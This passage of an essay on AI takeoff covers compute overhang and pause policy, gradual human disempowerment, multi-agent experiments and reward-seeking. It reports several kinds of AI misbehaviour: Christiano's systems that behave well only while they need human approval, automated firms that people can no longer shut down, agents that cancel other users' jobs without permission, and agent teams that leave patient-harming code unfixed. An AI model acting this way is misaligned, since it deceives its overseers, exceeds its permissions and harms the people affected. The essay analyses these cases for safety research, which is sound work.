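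Altman made the argument very briefly. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* tries to fill in the steps. Its two writers, who did not work at OpenAI, did not fully accept the argument but found it stronger than they had expected.

They concede that a long timeline followed by a slow takeoff would be better still, since it would allow just as much time during takeoff and more time before it. But they argue that a slow takeoff becomes less likely the longer people wait. In 2023 a handful of Western companies led the field, most of them said they took the risks seriously, and it was easy to see who was buying enough chips to compete. Later there might be more companies, some of them Chinese. The supply of computing power might also jump because of a new chip technology, a surge in investment or the end of a moratorium.

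The argument also depends on a month during takeoff being worth more than a month before it. This is plausible because researchers could then experiment on powerful systems and use each generation to help align the next, and because governments tend to write rules in response to things they can see. If so, it makes sense to give up some time before takeoff to gain time during it. A leading company might even do good by using up all the spare computing power it can find, although this would bring AGI sooner.

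One reader objected that companies can choose to speed up, but nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, because what happens afterwards depends mostly on the technology. The same reader thought speeding up might still be the better bet, and imagined two equally likely worlds. In one, takeoff is fast and alignment is hard, so speeding up cuts the chance of survival from 1% to zero. In the other, overhangs matter and alignment is only tricky, so speeding up raises the chance from 5% to 50%. The average chance of survival is 25% if companies speed up and 3% if they don't. But this assumes that speeding up helps in the second world, which is the point in dispute.

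Another reader tried to estimate how much later time a pause would remove, assuming that hardware and algorithms contribute equally to progress and that only hardware improves during a pause. A six-month pause would then add six months at today's level of capability and remove about three at a higher level. The pause is worthwhile if a later month is worth less than two present ones. A third reader guessed that time during takeoff is ten times as valuable for alignment research as time before it. If so, the pause gains six months and loses the equivalent of thirty. Both figures are guesses, but they show how much the argument depends on when a pause happens.

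The argument also relies on the assumption that hardware will keep improving whatever governments do. Chipmaking depends on a fragile supply chain that runs through several countries, so governments might find it easier to slow hardware than software. A pause that also covered chip factories would let much less computing power accumulate.

OpenAI's later spending is consistent with one part of Altman's argument but hard to reconcile with another. By early 2024, critics were writing that his chipmaking ambitions undercut the company's safety strategy. He then pursued data-centre deals aggressively, and an estimate that Second Thoughts cited in May 2026 put OpenAI's contracted future capacity at twice Anthropic's. Using chips as soon as they exist prevents an overhang in the policy sense. But Altman had hoped for a slow takeoff partly because computing power would be limited, and his deals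 helped to expand the supply. They also increased the overhang in Bostrom's sense, because every new data centre adds machines that could run the first very capable AI.

### The search for a precedent

If pauses tend to end in a sudden leap, the history of other technologies should contain some examples. In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger looked for them and summed up the answer as "No." He searched several hundred graphs from the Performance Curve Database, whose 135 entries mostly track a technology's cost and output over time, and from the 21 case studies in AI Impacts' earlier work on technological jumps. He looked for a clear trend, a pause caused by something outside the technology, and then rapid growth back to the trend because some important input had kept improving.

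The closest match was the land speed record. Nobody broke it between 1939 and 1947, and there was no significant progress until 1963, when a jet-powered car took the record for the first time. Speeds then rose extremely quickly for two years. The cause also fits, because the Second World War interrupted record attempts but hastened the development of jet engines, which private buyers could not easily get until after 1958. Even so, the record did not quite return to its old trend, and another pause soon followed. Few people were spending much money on the problem, and Heninger suspected that somebody would have fitted a jet engine sooner if the field had been more important.

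Other cases matched less well. The capacity of optical cables paused and then caught up with its trend, but the pause had an internal cause: engineers had to make three changes at once before the next design would work. The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933, while industrial methods improved and other countries kept producing it. Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper, though Heninger could not find cost figures. Advocates of nuclear power say that relaxing safety rules could make reactors ten times cheaper to build, which is far less than the roughly millionfold fall implied by extending the 1960s trend to the present.

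Another possible example of overhang came up in the discussion under *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, a copy of the essay on the forum LessWrong. The US Navy's tonnage seems to show an overhang between the world wars, and perhaps the Italian navy's does too, but the tonnage of the other great powers' navies does not. This case is closer to the feared AI scenario than car racing is, because rival states had agreed to limit their fleets and later rearmed.

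Heninger gave several reasons why overhangs might be rare. Temporary bans often outlast their end dates, because the people who won them are still there when the date approaches and the industry that opposed them has less money and influence. When a ban ends, some restrictions usually remain. American scientists halted all experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and replaced the ban with strict guidelines a year later, and the rules are still tighter than before 1974. A ban also deters investors and students. Investors may return quickly once it ends, but replacing people who chose other careers takes longer.

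The last reason is that chipmakers depend on AI far more than makers of jet engines depend on racing cars. Racing cars make up almost none of the market for jet engines, so the engines kept improving without them. AI companies are among the biggest buyers of GPUs, and AI is the only use for Google's TPU chips, so chipmakers would have less reason to invest if AI development stopped.

Heninger concluded that overhang was still worth considering, but people should not expect it by default. The several hundred graphs are weaker evidence than their number might suggest, because a graph can count against overhang only if an outside event stopped the technology while its main input kept improving. Heninger does not say how many graphs met that condition.

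A reader of AI Impacts also suggested why AI might be an exception. Most technologies improve through research on the technology itself, which a pause would stop. AI may be limited mainly by computing power, which will keep getting cheaper whether or not anyone pauses frontier AI. This is a good reason to distrust the historical comparison, but it does not address Heninger's point about demand. If AI needs a large share of the world's best chips, the companies that make those chips also depend on demand from AI. A ban on all AI development would cut their sales sharply, but a ban on training alone would still let them sell chips to companies that run existing models.

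### Which facts decide the matter

Stein-Perlman argued that a limit on training leads to rapid progress later only if the limit ends suddenly or companies evade it, and if progress can also largely catch up with where it would have been without the limit.

To judge whether progress could catch up after a pause, he suggested imagining a model trained in 2018 with as much computing power as GPT-4. If it would have been nearly as good as GPT-4, computing power matters most, and companies could make up for a pause quickly. If it would have been much worse, companies would still have to do most of the research they had missed. He thought the truth was somewhere in between but did not know where. The answer also matters to a company that pauses alone, because it will use up its lead if it cannot catch up afterwards.

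AI development is unlikely to catch up fully after a pause, because companies learn from each model they train and a pause would interrupt that learning. A training run of 10²⁸ arithmetic operations would go better if the company had done one a tenth as large the year before. A pause would also interrupt the revenue, investment, recruiting and user data that better models bring in, and the help they give with research.

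How a limit ends depends more on politics. It might expire on a fixed date, a court might strike it down, or a government might drop it because a rival's progress alarms it. Stein-Perlman therefore advised people who propose a limit to decide in advance what will follow it, such as safety audits or a limit that rises gradually. Some ways of slowing AI avoid this problem. Making computing power more expensive, for example, does not build up an unused stock of it.

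Even if a burst of progress after a pause let AI catch up completely, it would only be as capable as it would have been on that date without the pause. But people would have had less time with the intermediate systems to do safety research and adapt to AI. How serious that loss is depends on how much researchers would have learned from those systems.

### How much hardware would pile up

In May 2026, Second Thoughts reported that the world's installed AI computing power was doubling every seven months. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of 2^(t/7) during a halt of *t* months. The table also gives the result if the halt slowed growth to one doubling every 14 months.

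| Length of halt | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 14 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 1.15× | 1.07× |
| 6 months | 1.8× | 1.3× |
| 1 year | 3.3× | 1.8× |
| 2 years | 11× | 3.3× |
| 5 years | 380× | 20× |

The seven-month column gives upper limits on the jump in training hardware. The figures rest on the assumptions that chipmakers lose no sales or investment because of the halt, that companies devote the same share of their chips to training afterwards as before, that every restriction ends on the same day, and that companies can immediately make good use of the extra hardware. They exclude improvements in software, which would add to the jump if research on efficiency continued.

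Five years of doubling every seven months is implausible even without a pause. Second Thoughts expects AI to be using most of the world's advanced chipmaking capacity by 2030, and supply could not keep growing at this rate after that. It also says that AI computing power has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022, an average doubling time of about five months, so growth may already have slowed. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* says that the largest data centres take years to build, with Meta's Hyperion taking four or five, and that a major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years.

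Money could run short as well. *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion from it. A ban on new models would make that gap harder to close.

Because of these long lead times, the upper limits are most realistic for short pauses. During a halt of a few months, builders would finish projects already under way, so hardware would grow almost as fast as before. During a five-year halt, they would have time to cancel the next round of data centres and factories. The alarming estimate for a five-year pause is therefore probably far too high, while the estimates for short pauses are roughly right but small.

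A gradual end to the pause would also help. If a one-year pause stored up 3.3 times as much hardware, and regulators then let the largest training runs double every five months instead of every seven, training would take two and a half years to catch up with the hardware. Progress would be faster than usual during that time, but it would not jump.

### From spare capacity to shortage

AI did benefit from a looser kind of overhang. According to Second Thoughts, manufacturers were already making close to 100 million GPUs a year before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, mostly for video games, and could easily switch their factories to AI chips. A huge amount of digital text was also available for training. AI companies drew on this spare capacity over several years, because they first had to raise money, order chips and build data centres. Bostrom's scenario is faster because the machines are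 already running when the software arrives.

By the spring of 2026, computing capacity had become scarce. AI agents can work on a task for hours, and one programmer may run many of them at once. AI providers tightened their usage limits, and rents for four-year-old Nvidia H100 chips rose sharply after years of decline.

The shortage eased somewhat in the autumn. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported "a sudden overhang of supply" in November. Parekh's (2026) *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* reported that SpaceX cut the rent on small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12, and that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 older chips.

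But the chips best suited to training large models were still in short supply. According to 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), Elon Musk said that rents were falling mainly for clusters of fewer than 5,000 chips without fast connections, and were still rising steeply for large, well-connected clusters.

A shortage of this kind does not rule out an overhang after a pause. If a government banned training, companies could use their large clusters to serve customers, then switch them back to training when the ban ended. But the shortage does show how much the chip market now depends on AI, which strengthens Heninger's argument that a broad ban would slow hardware growth.

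### From pausing to pacing

In March 2023, an open letter asked AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Critics warned that an overhang would build up during the pause. Many supporters replied that they wanted the pause to allow time for lasting rules and did not intend to remove every limit when it ended. Also in 2023, Stein-Perlman called the general claim that slowing AI would create a dangerous overhang "far too strong".

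In 2023 Amodei objected to slowing down because he thought the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them, an objection unrelated to overhang. By September 2026 he thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if people used the time for alignment research.

This is close to OpenAI's premise that time during takeoff is worth more than time before it. In 2023, that premise was a reason to save any slowdown for later, but by late 2026 it was a reason to slow down, because AI was already speeding up AI research. Someone who accepted OpenAI's argument should therefore have become more willing to support a slowdown as AI improved.

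By then, the debate had moved from whether to stop AI development to how to control its speed. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, proposes four kinds of rule:

- Under a temporary pause, companies would have to use all their computing power to serve outside customers.
- They might instead have to use at least 70% of it for customers and 25% for safety research whose results they publish, which would leave 5% for making AI more capable.
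- Another rule would let them use AI in AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier.
- The most ambitious rule would require each company to keep the risk of an existential catastrophe below a set level, such as 1% a month, as judged by independent assessors.

The pause is the simplest of these to enforce and the most likely to create an overhang. Revenue from customers would continue to fund data centres, so hardware would keep accumulating. The group also warns that companies could stockpile training data and that human researchers would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently. It sees the pause as a stopgap until the government can introduce rules that let training resume.

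Another drawback of the rule on shares of computing power is that it gains most of its extra time while AI is still relatively weak. The nine-month rule has a larger effect at high levels of capability and if takeoff is fast. In August, the group considered the limit on risk the best option in principle, but hard to carry out well. By December, it was arguing against relying on risk assessments yet, and in favour of capping the computing power that companies use for AI research.

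Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Anthropic also promised that after training each model that advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using that model in research to make later models more capable. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

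Six weeks of growth would add at most about 15% to the world's AI hardware, so the overhang from this delay is trivial. The benefit may be small too. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calculated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he thought this was a slight underestimate. Anthropic delayed one stage of training while the rest of its research continued, so on this estimate the company would make up well over 90% of the lost time. Opponents of a pause had predicted this catch-up, but it comes mainly from the continuing research. A pause that also stopped the research would lose much less of its effect.

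The waiting period delays progress more because it slows the research itself. Lifland estimated that waiting 14 days after each model throughout takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei wants legislation to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If that began in January 2027 and covered every improvement to a model, Lifland expected it to delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

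Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait for each generation of models hopelessly inadequate. Over six generations, the waits would add up to 12 weeks. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate a slowdown with China, because he expects the alignment of superintelligent AI to take many years. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a full stop "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland and Amodei disagree about how hard alignment is and what China would do, and neither treats overhang as the main issue.

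### How much weight each danger deserved

In 2023, critics of a pause gave too much weight to overhang in its policy sense. Even at the growth rate Second Thoughts reported in 2026, the stock of hardware would have grown to at most 1.8 times its initial level during the six-month pause proposed in the open letter. That is less than the industry normally adds in a year, and AI was still far from the stage where losing a few months would have mattered most. Amodei's doubt about how useful the time would have been was a better objection. It is hard to tell how much the overhang argument affected events, since companies also had strong commercial reasons to keep going.

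The same danger deserves more attention in plans for a slowdown of many years. A country that kept building data centres during the slowdown, then dropped every restriction because a rival had broken the agreement, could see a very rapid rise in capability. Nobody has tried a full pause, so the evidence comes from loose analogies and models. But the remedy is fairly clear. The slowdown's designers should limit hardware growth or raise the ceiling on training in stages.

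Bostrom's meaning of "compute overhang" has probably received too little weight. It has less to do with pauses. It concerns how many machines could run a new AI, including those already running older models, so it still matters during a chip shortage, though talk of a shortage can make it seem out of date. At eight chips per copy, the 50,000 chips that Anthropic no longer wanted could run 6,250 copies of a model like GPT-4. Newer models may need more chips per copy, but the leading companies also have many more than 50,000 chips.

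Companies already run many copies of each new model, and this has not caused a catastrophe because the models have not been capable enough. A company that trained the first AI able to do all of the company's research could put thousands of copies to work on the next model that same day. A cap on the size of training runs would not prevent this, because the company would already have the model and the chips to run it. A waiting period before the company puts the copies to work would delay this step, though Anthropic's lasts only two weeks.

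## Gradual loss of human influence: the danger that needs a slow takeoff

A sudden jump in capability, a runaway project and a compute overhang are dangerous because they leave people little time to react. But people could also lose control of their future over many years, as companies and governments hand one job after another to AI. Anyone who expected a single system to take over within weeks had little reason to study this gradual loss, since the takeover would come first.

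In *What are the top priorities in a slow-takeoff, multipolar world?*, Addison (2021) describes having believed in a fast takeoff for years, with fairly concrete ideas about how to prepare for one. By August 2021, Addison was "at least half-persuaded" that takeoff would be slow and involve many actors, but had much less idea what to do about it.

### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These institutions also depend on people to work, pay taxes, fight wars and pass on ideas. In the United States, about 60% of GDP pays for labour and consumer spending makes up about 70%, so companies mostly have to employ people and sell to them. This dependence is easy to overlook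 because nobody has seen a society without it.

AI could weaken it in several steps:

1. AI becomes cheaper and better than people at more and more jobs, including management. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to firms that don't.
2. Less of the economy's income goes to workers. They have less to spend and less bargaining power, and companies gain more by selling to other automated companies.
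3. Governments raise more of their revenue from AI companies and less from workers. AI also replaces officials, police and soldiers, so a government loses less by ignoring its citizens.
4. Companies use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more people.

People could gradually lose influence even if every AI system did what it was told. In the milder outcome, they get richer but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the worse one, automated industries outbid them for land and energy until many people cannot afford necessities.

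Kulveit and colleagues compare future governments to those funded by oil revenue, which need little from their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. The analogy only loosely supports the third step. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions may survive even when a government depends less on its citizens.

Culture could change in a similar way. An ideology that ruins the people who believe it has usually died out with them, which has limited the harm it can do. That limit would disappear if AI systems could keep spreading the ideology. A small early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in training data, and a few lines of prompting can now produce similar behaviour in other companies'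 models. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because AI systems reproduce it easily.

### Better numbers and worse results

Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* explains why people might not notice that things are getting worse. Machine learning improves by trial and error, so it works best on goals that people can measure quickly. By trying many messages, a system could learn how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but it cannot learn in the same way whether voting for Alice would help create the society Bob wants.

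As AI takes over more decisions, the gap between what people measure and what they want could widen. Police departments might reduce complaints by suppressing them, and investors might own more on paper while losing control over what companies do. Fixes for these problems would work for a while, as in Christiano's story of the colluding factory AI. Eventually the system would become too complicated for people to fix without AI, and that AI would also be pursuing something easy to measure. Many people would still be getting richer, so even experts would disagree about whether anything was wrong.

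Christiano adds a more violent ending, in which some systems have learned to seek influence and behave well only while they need human approval. He points out that if safety work catches every small failure early, there may be no medium-sized accident to convince people that they depend too heavily on AI.

### Why replacing one company would not help

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes a similar process with more emphasis on competition. In its "Production Web" story, companies buy software that helps managers make decisions, then let it replace the managers. The most automated companies do business fastest, so they trade increasingly with one another. Soon they can mine, build and manufacture without human help. They sell excellent goods at very low prices, so regulators struggle to prove harm. By the time people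 agree that something is wrong, they depend on these companies and cannot shut them down. The companies eventually use up or destroy things that humans need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch tells three versions of the story, all with the same ending. Managers lose their jobs before engineers in one version and after them in another. In the third, banks automate to keep up, and countries with strict rules relax them because countries with looser rules are growing faster. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach the same result no matter who carries out each step. If competition drives it, stopping or aligning one company changes little, because another will take its place. Governments would also have to reduce the competitive pressure or make cooperation more advantageous.

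One objection to Critch's story is that a company could automate fully, trade just as efficiently and still serve its shareholders, who presumably want breathable air. But a company's owners may all want clean air and still profit from polluting it, because each company causes only a small part of the damage. Governments have often controlled pollution through regulation, though, so Critch's story also requires them to fail to control the harm from automated companies.

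### How slow is slow?

The process needs several competing actors and enough time for AI to spread through the economy, but it may not need decades. In one of Critch's versions, automated organisations have business deals with almost every major company by day 150 and are covering the Earth with factories in the second year. In Christiano's story, many people are using AI, which he considers less likely the faster takeoff is. In a very fast takeoff, he expects much the same problems to arise inside a single laboratory.

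The timing depends on how large an advantage automation brings. Suppose automated firms produce 10% of output, and other firms never automate and grow by 5% a year.

| Yearly growth of automated firms | Time for their share to rise from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 94 years |
| 30% | 21 years |
| 100% | 7 years |

Other firms would copy the successful ones, so the change could be much quicker. Critch expects it to be quick. Kulveit and colleagues quote his 2024 estimate of an additional 50% chance that humanity gradually hands control to AI in a way that leads to extinction, with most of that probability falling between 2030 and 2040. People can therefore call the danger gradual and still think there is little time to prevent it.

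### Does alignment research cover both worlds?

Addison's forum post compared priorities for the two kinds of takeoff. For a fast takeoff led by one project, the main tasks were to make leading AI companies care about safety and to solve alignment as rigorously as possible, because there would be only one chance. Addison thought that in a slow takeoff with many actors, alignment might be easier but companies harder to persuade, since they would be making more money by ignoring safety. Addison also thought AI propaganda or powerful companies might weaken governments, but worried most about a race to the bottom.

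Steven Byrnes, who disclosed that he worked on alignment, replied that alignment research was a top priority whether takeoff was fast or slow, because a slow takeoff does not guarantee enough time to solve the problem. He thought a century would probably be enough, but ten years might be enough only if someone quickly found a simple, cheap solution that everyone could understand. Companies and governments would then still have to agree to use it, which could take years or decades. He also wanted researchers to work out early which approaches to AGI were safest, because nobody could stop people from using a dangerous one once its code was public.

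Byrnes's other argument was about the "alignment tax", the extra time and resources needed to make an AI system safe. A low tax makes a careful project more likely to finish first in a fast takeoff, and makes it easier to persuade every company to be careful in a slow one. Companies might accept 1% more training time, but they would probably refuse if safety took a hundred times as much computing power and three extra years of tests.

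Addison assumed a tax of about 10% and expected a trillion-dollar company to resist it more than a small laboratory would. A commenter called Mauricio doubted this, arguing that small accidents are more likely to happen and frighten people in a slow takeoff, and that companies that expect a public reaction have a reason to spend money on safety. Addison found these points reasonable.

Byrnes makes a good case that work on misaligned AI transfers between the two worlds. This work transfers less well to gradual disempowerment, which could happen even if every AI system did what its owner asked. A lower alignment tax could speed up disempowerment, because AI's unreliability is one of the main reasons firms still employ people to check its work. One reader of Critch's essay still guessed that technical researchers would do more good by working on alignment, but thought researchers should give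 more weight to their own interests than to this difference.

### The case for leaving it until later

Superintelligence may arrive before institutions have stopped depending on people. So far, AI has taken over research at Anthropic faster than it has changed the wider economy. If that pattern continues, the people and AI systems that control a few laboratories could determine the future before most of the economy is automated.

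Even if superintelligence does not arrive first, it might be better to solve alignment and then ask AI for help with everything else, since an aligned AI could presumably design better institutions than anyone can today. If alignment fails, better institutions will probably not save us. So an hour spent on alignment now looks more valuable than an hour spent redesigning the tax system for 2040.

This argument is strong if one trustworthy system ends up in charge, or if the leading actors are willing to cooperate. It is weaker if several companies or countries each have a powerful AI that obeys them, because they will still be competing. A company could ask its AI how to keep human workers influential, get an excellent answer, and ignore it because a rival would otherwise win its customers. AI might also help with that problem by negotiating agreements or checking that everyone keeps them.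 Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest developing AI delegates to represent people's interests, along with better tools for forecasting and bargaining. But people would have to start using such tools while they still had the power to insist on an agreement.

That power may be hard to recover. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI "employees", who together would be much more powerful than humans. Counting the AI systems, almost everyone doing anything in the world would oppose a return to human control.

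Another reason to give the danger low priority is that people may resist. *Why do we need social singularity?* criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing only feedback that makes matters worse. People interpret new technologies, organise against them and sometimes change their course, so a society is unlikely to slide towards disaster without serious opposition. However, the paper also argues that fear of what AI is about to do could cause major social conflict before the AI itself arrives.

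### If people and organisations set the pace

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but think that the speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace more than progress in AI does. They reject the idea that superintelligence would remove every obstacle to changing society. Two of them had already compared AI with electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). In November 2026, the three announced a research organisation to study these human and organisational bottlenecks. They want to reform institutions and make society more resilient, which they consider the most neglected defence against AI risks.

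The slow growth of the world economy fits their view so far. If they are right, people should worry less about superintelligence arriving first and more about dangers that build up over years. People would also have more time to respond.

Kulveit and colleagues would probably agree that human organisations slow AI down, but they see this as the reason companies will remove people. If a firm waits for a human to approve every decision, a competitor can get ahead by dropping that step. The human who slows the firm down may also be the one who could refuse a harmful order. Which account is more accurate depends largely on whether laws and customs can keep such people in place when replacing them is profitable.

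### Experiments with groups of AI agents

Researchers can test whether AI agents that behave well alone also behave well together, even though they cannot run a thirty-year experiment on a society to see who ends up in control.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same task to a single Claude agent and to a team of nine, with one manager and eight programmers. The agents had to write software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers asked them to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27, which brought the average to at least $1,445. Because the agents could not meet both goals, they had to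 choose between saving lives and saving money.

Software from teams using Claude Mythos Preview caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than software from the single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for two less capable models. On another task, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. Testing one agent, or even a team on one task, is therefore a poor guide to how a team will behave on another.

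Srinivasan and colleagues traced much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. They had another Claude model read the agents' transcripts. Teams tested the finished software less often than single agents did and were less likely to notice that it would harm patients. When they did notice, they were less likely to fix it. Across all five models, the single agent scored 24 points higher on average, and these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of that advantage. On the news task, the behaviours consistently explained the gap for only one model.

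The researchers also tried to fix the problem. Group chats and reviews of one another's work did not reliably help. Appointing one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's code, raised the sepsis score by 26 points. Adding a written safety specification brought the gain to 32 points.

Those agents at least shared a goal. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, gave each user a separate agent and made the users share something scarce. They built 77 scenarios in four settings and compared the separate agents with a single coordinator serving everyone. These are the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the settings, where the separate agents could send each other messages:

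| What the users shared | Result measured | One coordinator | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A budget for running AI research jobs | Value of completed jobs, as a share of the maximum | 64% | 30% |
| Machines for testing code before a release | Value of the code released, as a share of the best feasible plan | 92% | 81% |
| A full clinic calendar, with medical facts spread over several calls | Urgent patients seen in time and displaced patients rebooked | 85% | 70% |

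In the fourth setting, which involved group meals and travel bookings, the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

Some of the failures were mundane. Agents ordering a meal often paid before reading a message they had already received. When software made them read their messages first, 73% of the failed Opus 5 runs succeeded on a second attempt, compared with 46% without this check. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 agents' success rate to 95% across all scenarios, above the coordinator's 84%.

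Other failures look more like the larger danger. As groups sharing a research budget grew from four users to sixteen, the share of agents that did anything fell from 82% to 25% for one GPT model, and from 66% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 5. GPT and Qwen agents often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without permission, about four to seven times per run. The group usually got more valuable work done in runs where this happened. A company that judged its agents only by total output could end up choosing the ones that ignore people's wishes.

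These experiments support one premise of gradual disempowerment, that a group can produce results its members would have avoided alone. They also weaken the hope that aligning each system separately will be enough. They provide much less evidence about whether governments stop serving people who no longer pay taxes, or whether companies that keep human managers go bankrupt, because the agents had no wealth to accumulate, nobody lost a job, and the researchers could change the rules after every run.

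The most successful remedies are also difficult to apply to a whole society. A software team can give one member authority over everyone else's work, but a country that did the same would give a great deal of power to very few people.

### Remedies that create other dangers

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI and Harvard, centers *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) on the problem that a measure that reduces one AI danger may increase another. Some dangers call for more control over AI, such as letting only governments and trusted users have the strongest models, while others call for spreading access widely so that nobody can dominate.

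Kulveit and colleagues describe similar conflicts between institutions. For example, if the state supports people who have lost their wages, they come to depend on the state, which no longer depends on them for taxes. The first two rows of the table are Barak's examples, and the rest are from Kulveit and colleagues.

| Measure | Danger it is meant to reduce | Danger it may increase |
|---|---|---|
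| Restrict the strongest models to trusted users | Terrorism and other misuse | A small group uses them to seize or keep power |
| Give many people and companies access | Concentrated power | More people can misuse them |
| Have the state share out income from AI | Poverty after jobs disappear | Citizens lose economic leverage over the state |
| Have the state regulate AI's influence on culture | Manipulation and harmful ideologies | The state controls what people see and believe |
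| Give voters more direct power | A government that ignores them | AI-driven changes in opinion affect the government more directly |
| Limit automation in one country | Loss of human influence there | Countries with less human influence become more powerful |

Wide access to AI also lets more companies compete by replacing people with AI, so it could speed up gradual disempowerment while reducing the risk of a coup. Stopping that competition might require the kind of central authority that makes a coup easier.

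Barak thinks a bad outcome would most likely be a "hot mess" with many causes, not just one. In one example, job losses turn the public against AI, and a serious but not catastrophic terrorist attack leads the US government to stop the release of new models. Companies keep developing AI in secret for research and national security. China then starts its own secret project, and eventually one side believes it has a temporary advantage and attacks. Restricting access responds to a real danger in this scenario, but it also helps start the race between the two countries.

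Barak is more optimistic than Kulveit and colleagues about the economy. He doubts that the United States could have a permanent underclass as long as it remains a democracy, because voters would force the government to act. That is plausible for income, but a government can pay people generously while they lose the ability to refuse work or withhold taxes, so the argument depends on elections continuing to restrain the government. Barak also notes that governments reacted quickly to Covid but slowly to climate change, and that AI risks may be more like climate change.

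He thinks a few measures would help in most scenarios, including better alignment and monitoring, stronger defences against cyberattacks and biological weapons, and laws against using AI for surveillance or a power grab. He also wants courts, legislatures and journalists to have access to strong AI so they can keep up with the governments and companies they oversee. This work is a good choice for someone who cannot tell which scenario is coming.

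### How the neglect looks in late 2026

Progress up to 2026 was gradual, so researchers who ignored gradual dangers because they expected a takeover within weeks had a poor reason. A very fast takeoff could still come first, but the field had time to study both possibilities.

Researchers also continued to neglect this danger after the forecast changed. Christiano and Critch had described the danger in some detail by 2021, yet in January 2025 Kulveit and colleagues wrote that misuse and abrupt takeover had motivated most work on existential risk from AI. Google DeepMind left structural risks out of the safety approach it published that year.

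It is much harder to say whether the danger is real. Optimists expect people to get richer while AI does more of the work, but the early stages of gradual disempowerment would look the same. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to measure how much institutions still need people. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, and how complex laws have become.

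"Gradual Disempowerment" acknowledges that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. It predicts that limits on AI's influence will serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more profit a limit costs, the harder people will try to get around it. The lack of a plan is the best remaining reason to rank this danger below others, since even a large danger deserves little extra effort if the effort achieves nothing. That reason doesn't apply to measuring human influence, which is cheap and useful at any speed of takeoff. If researchers wait to start measuring until AI has taken over most decisions, they will have no record of how much influence people had before.

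## Reward-seeking agents: the danger that seemed to fade with chatbots

What a particular AI system will try to do depends more on how its developers train it than on how fast AI develops or how many companies compete. Researchers who expected advanced AI to learn by trial and error worried that it would pursue a high score instead of the task the score was meant to measure. This danger, reward-seeking, seemed less pressing once the most capable systems were chatbots that had learned mainly by predicting human writing.

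### The score and the task

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training changes the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader can be a person, another model that predicts people's ratings, or a program that runs tests. Developers choose the score to represent what they want, but training responds only to the score.

A model can learn to do the right thing for the wrong reason. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI whose developers rewarded it for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the AI simply learned to run right.

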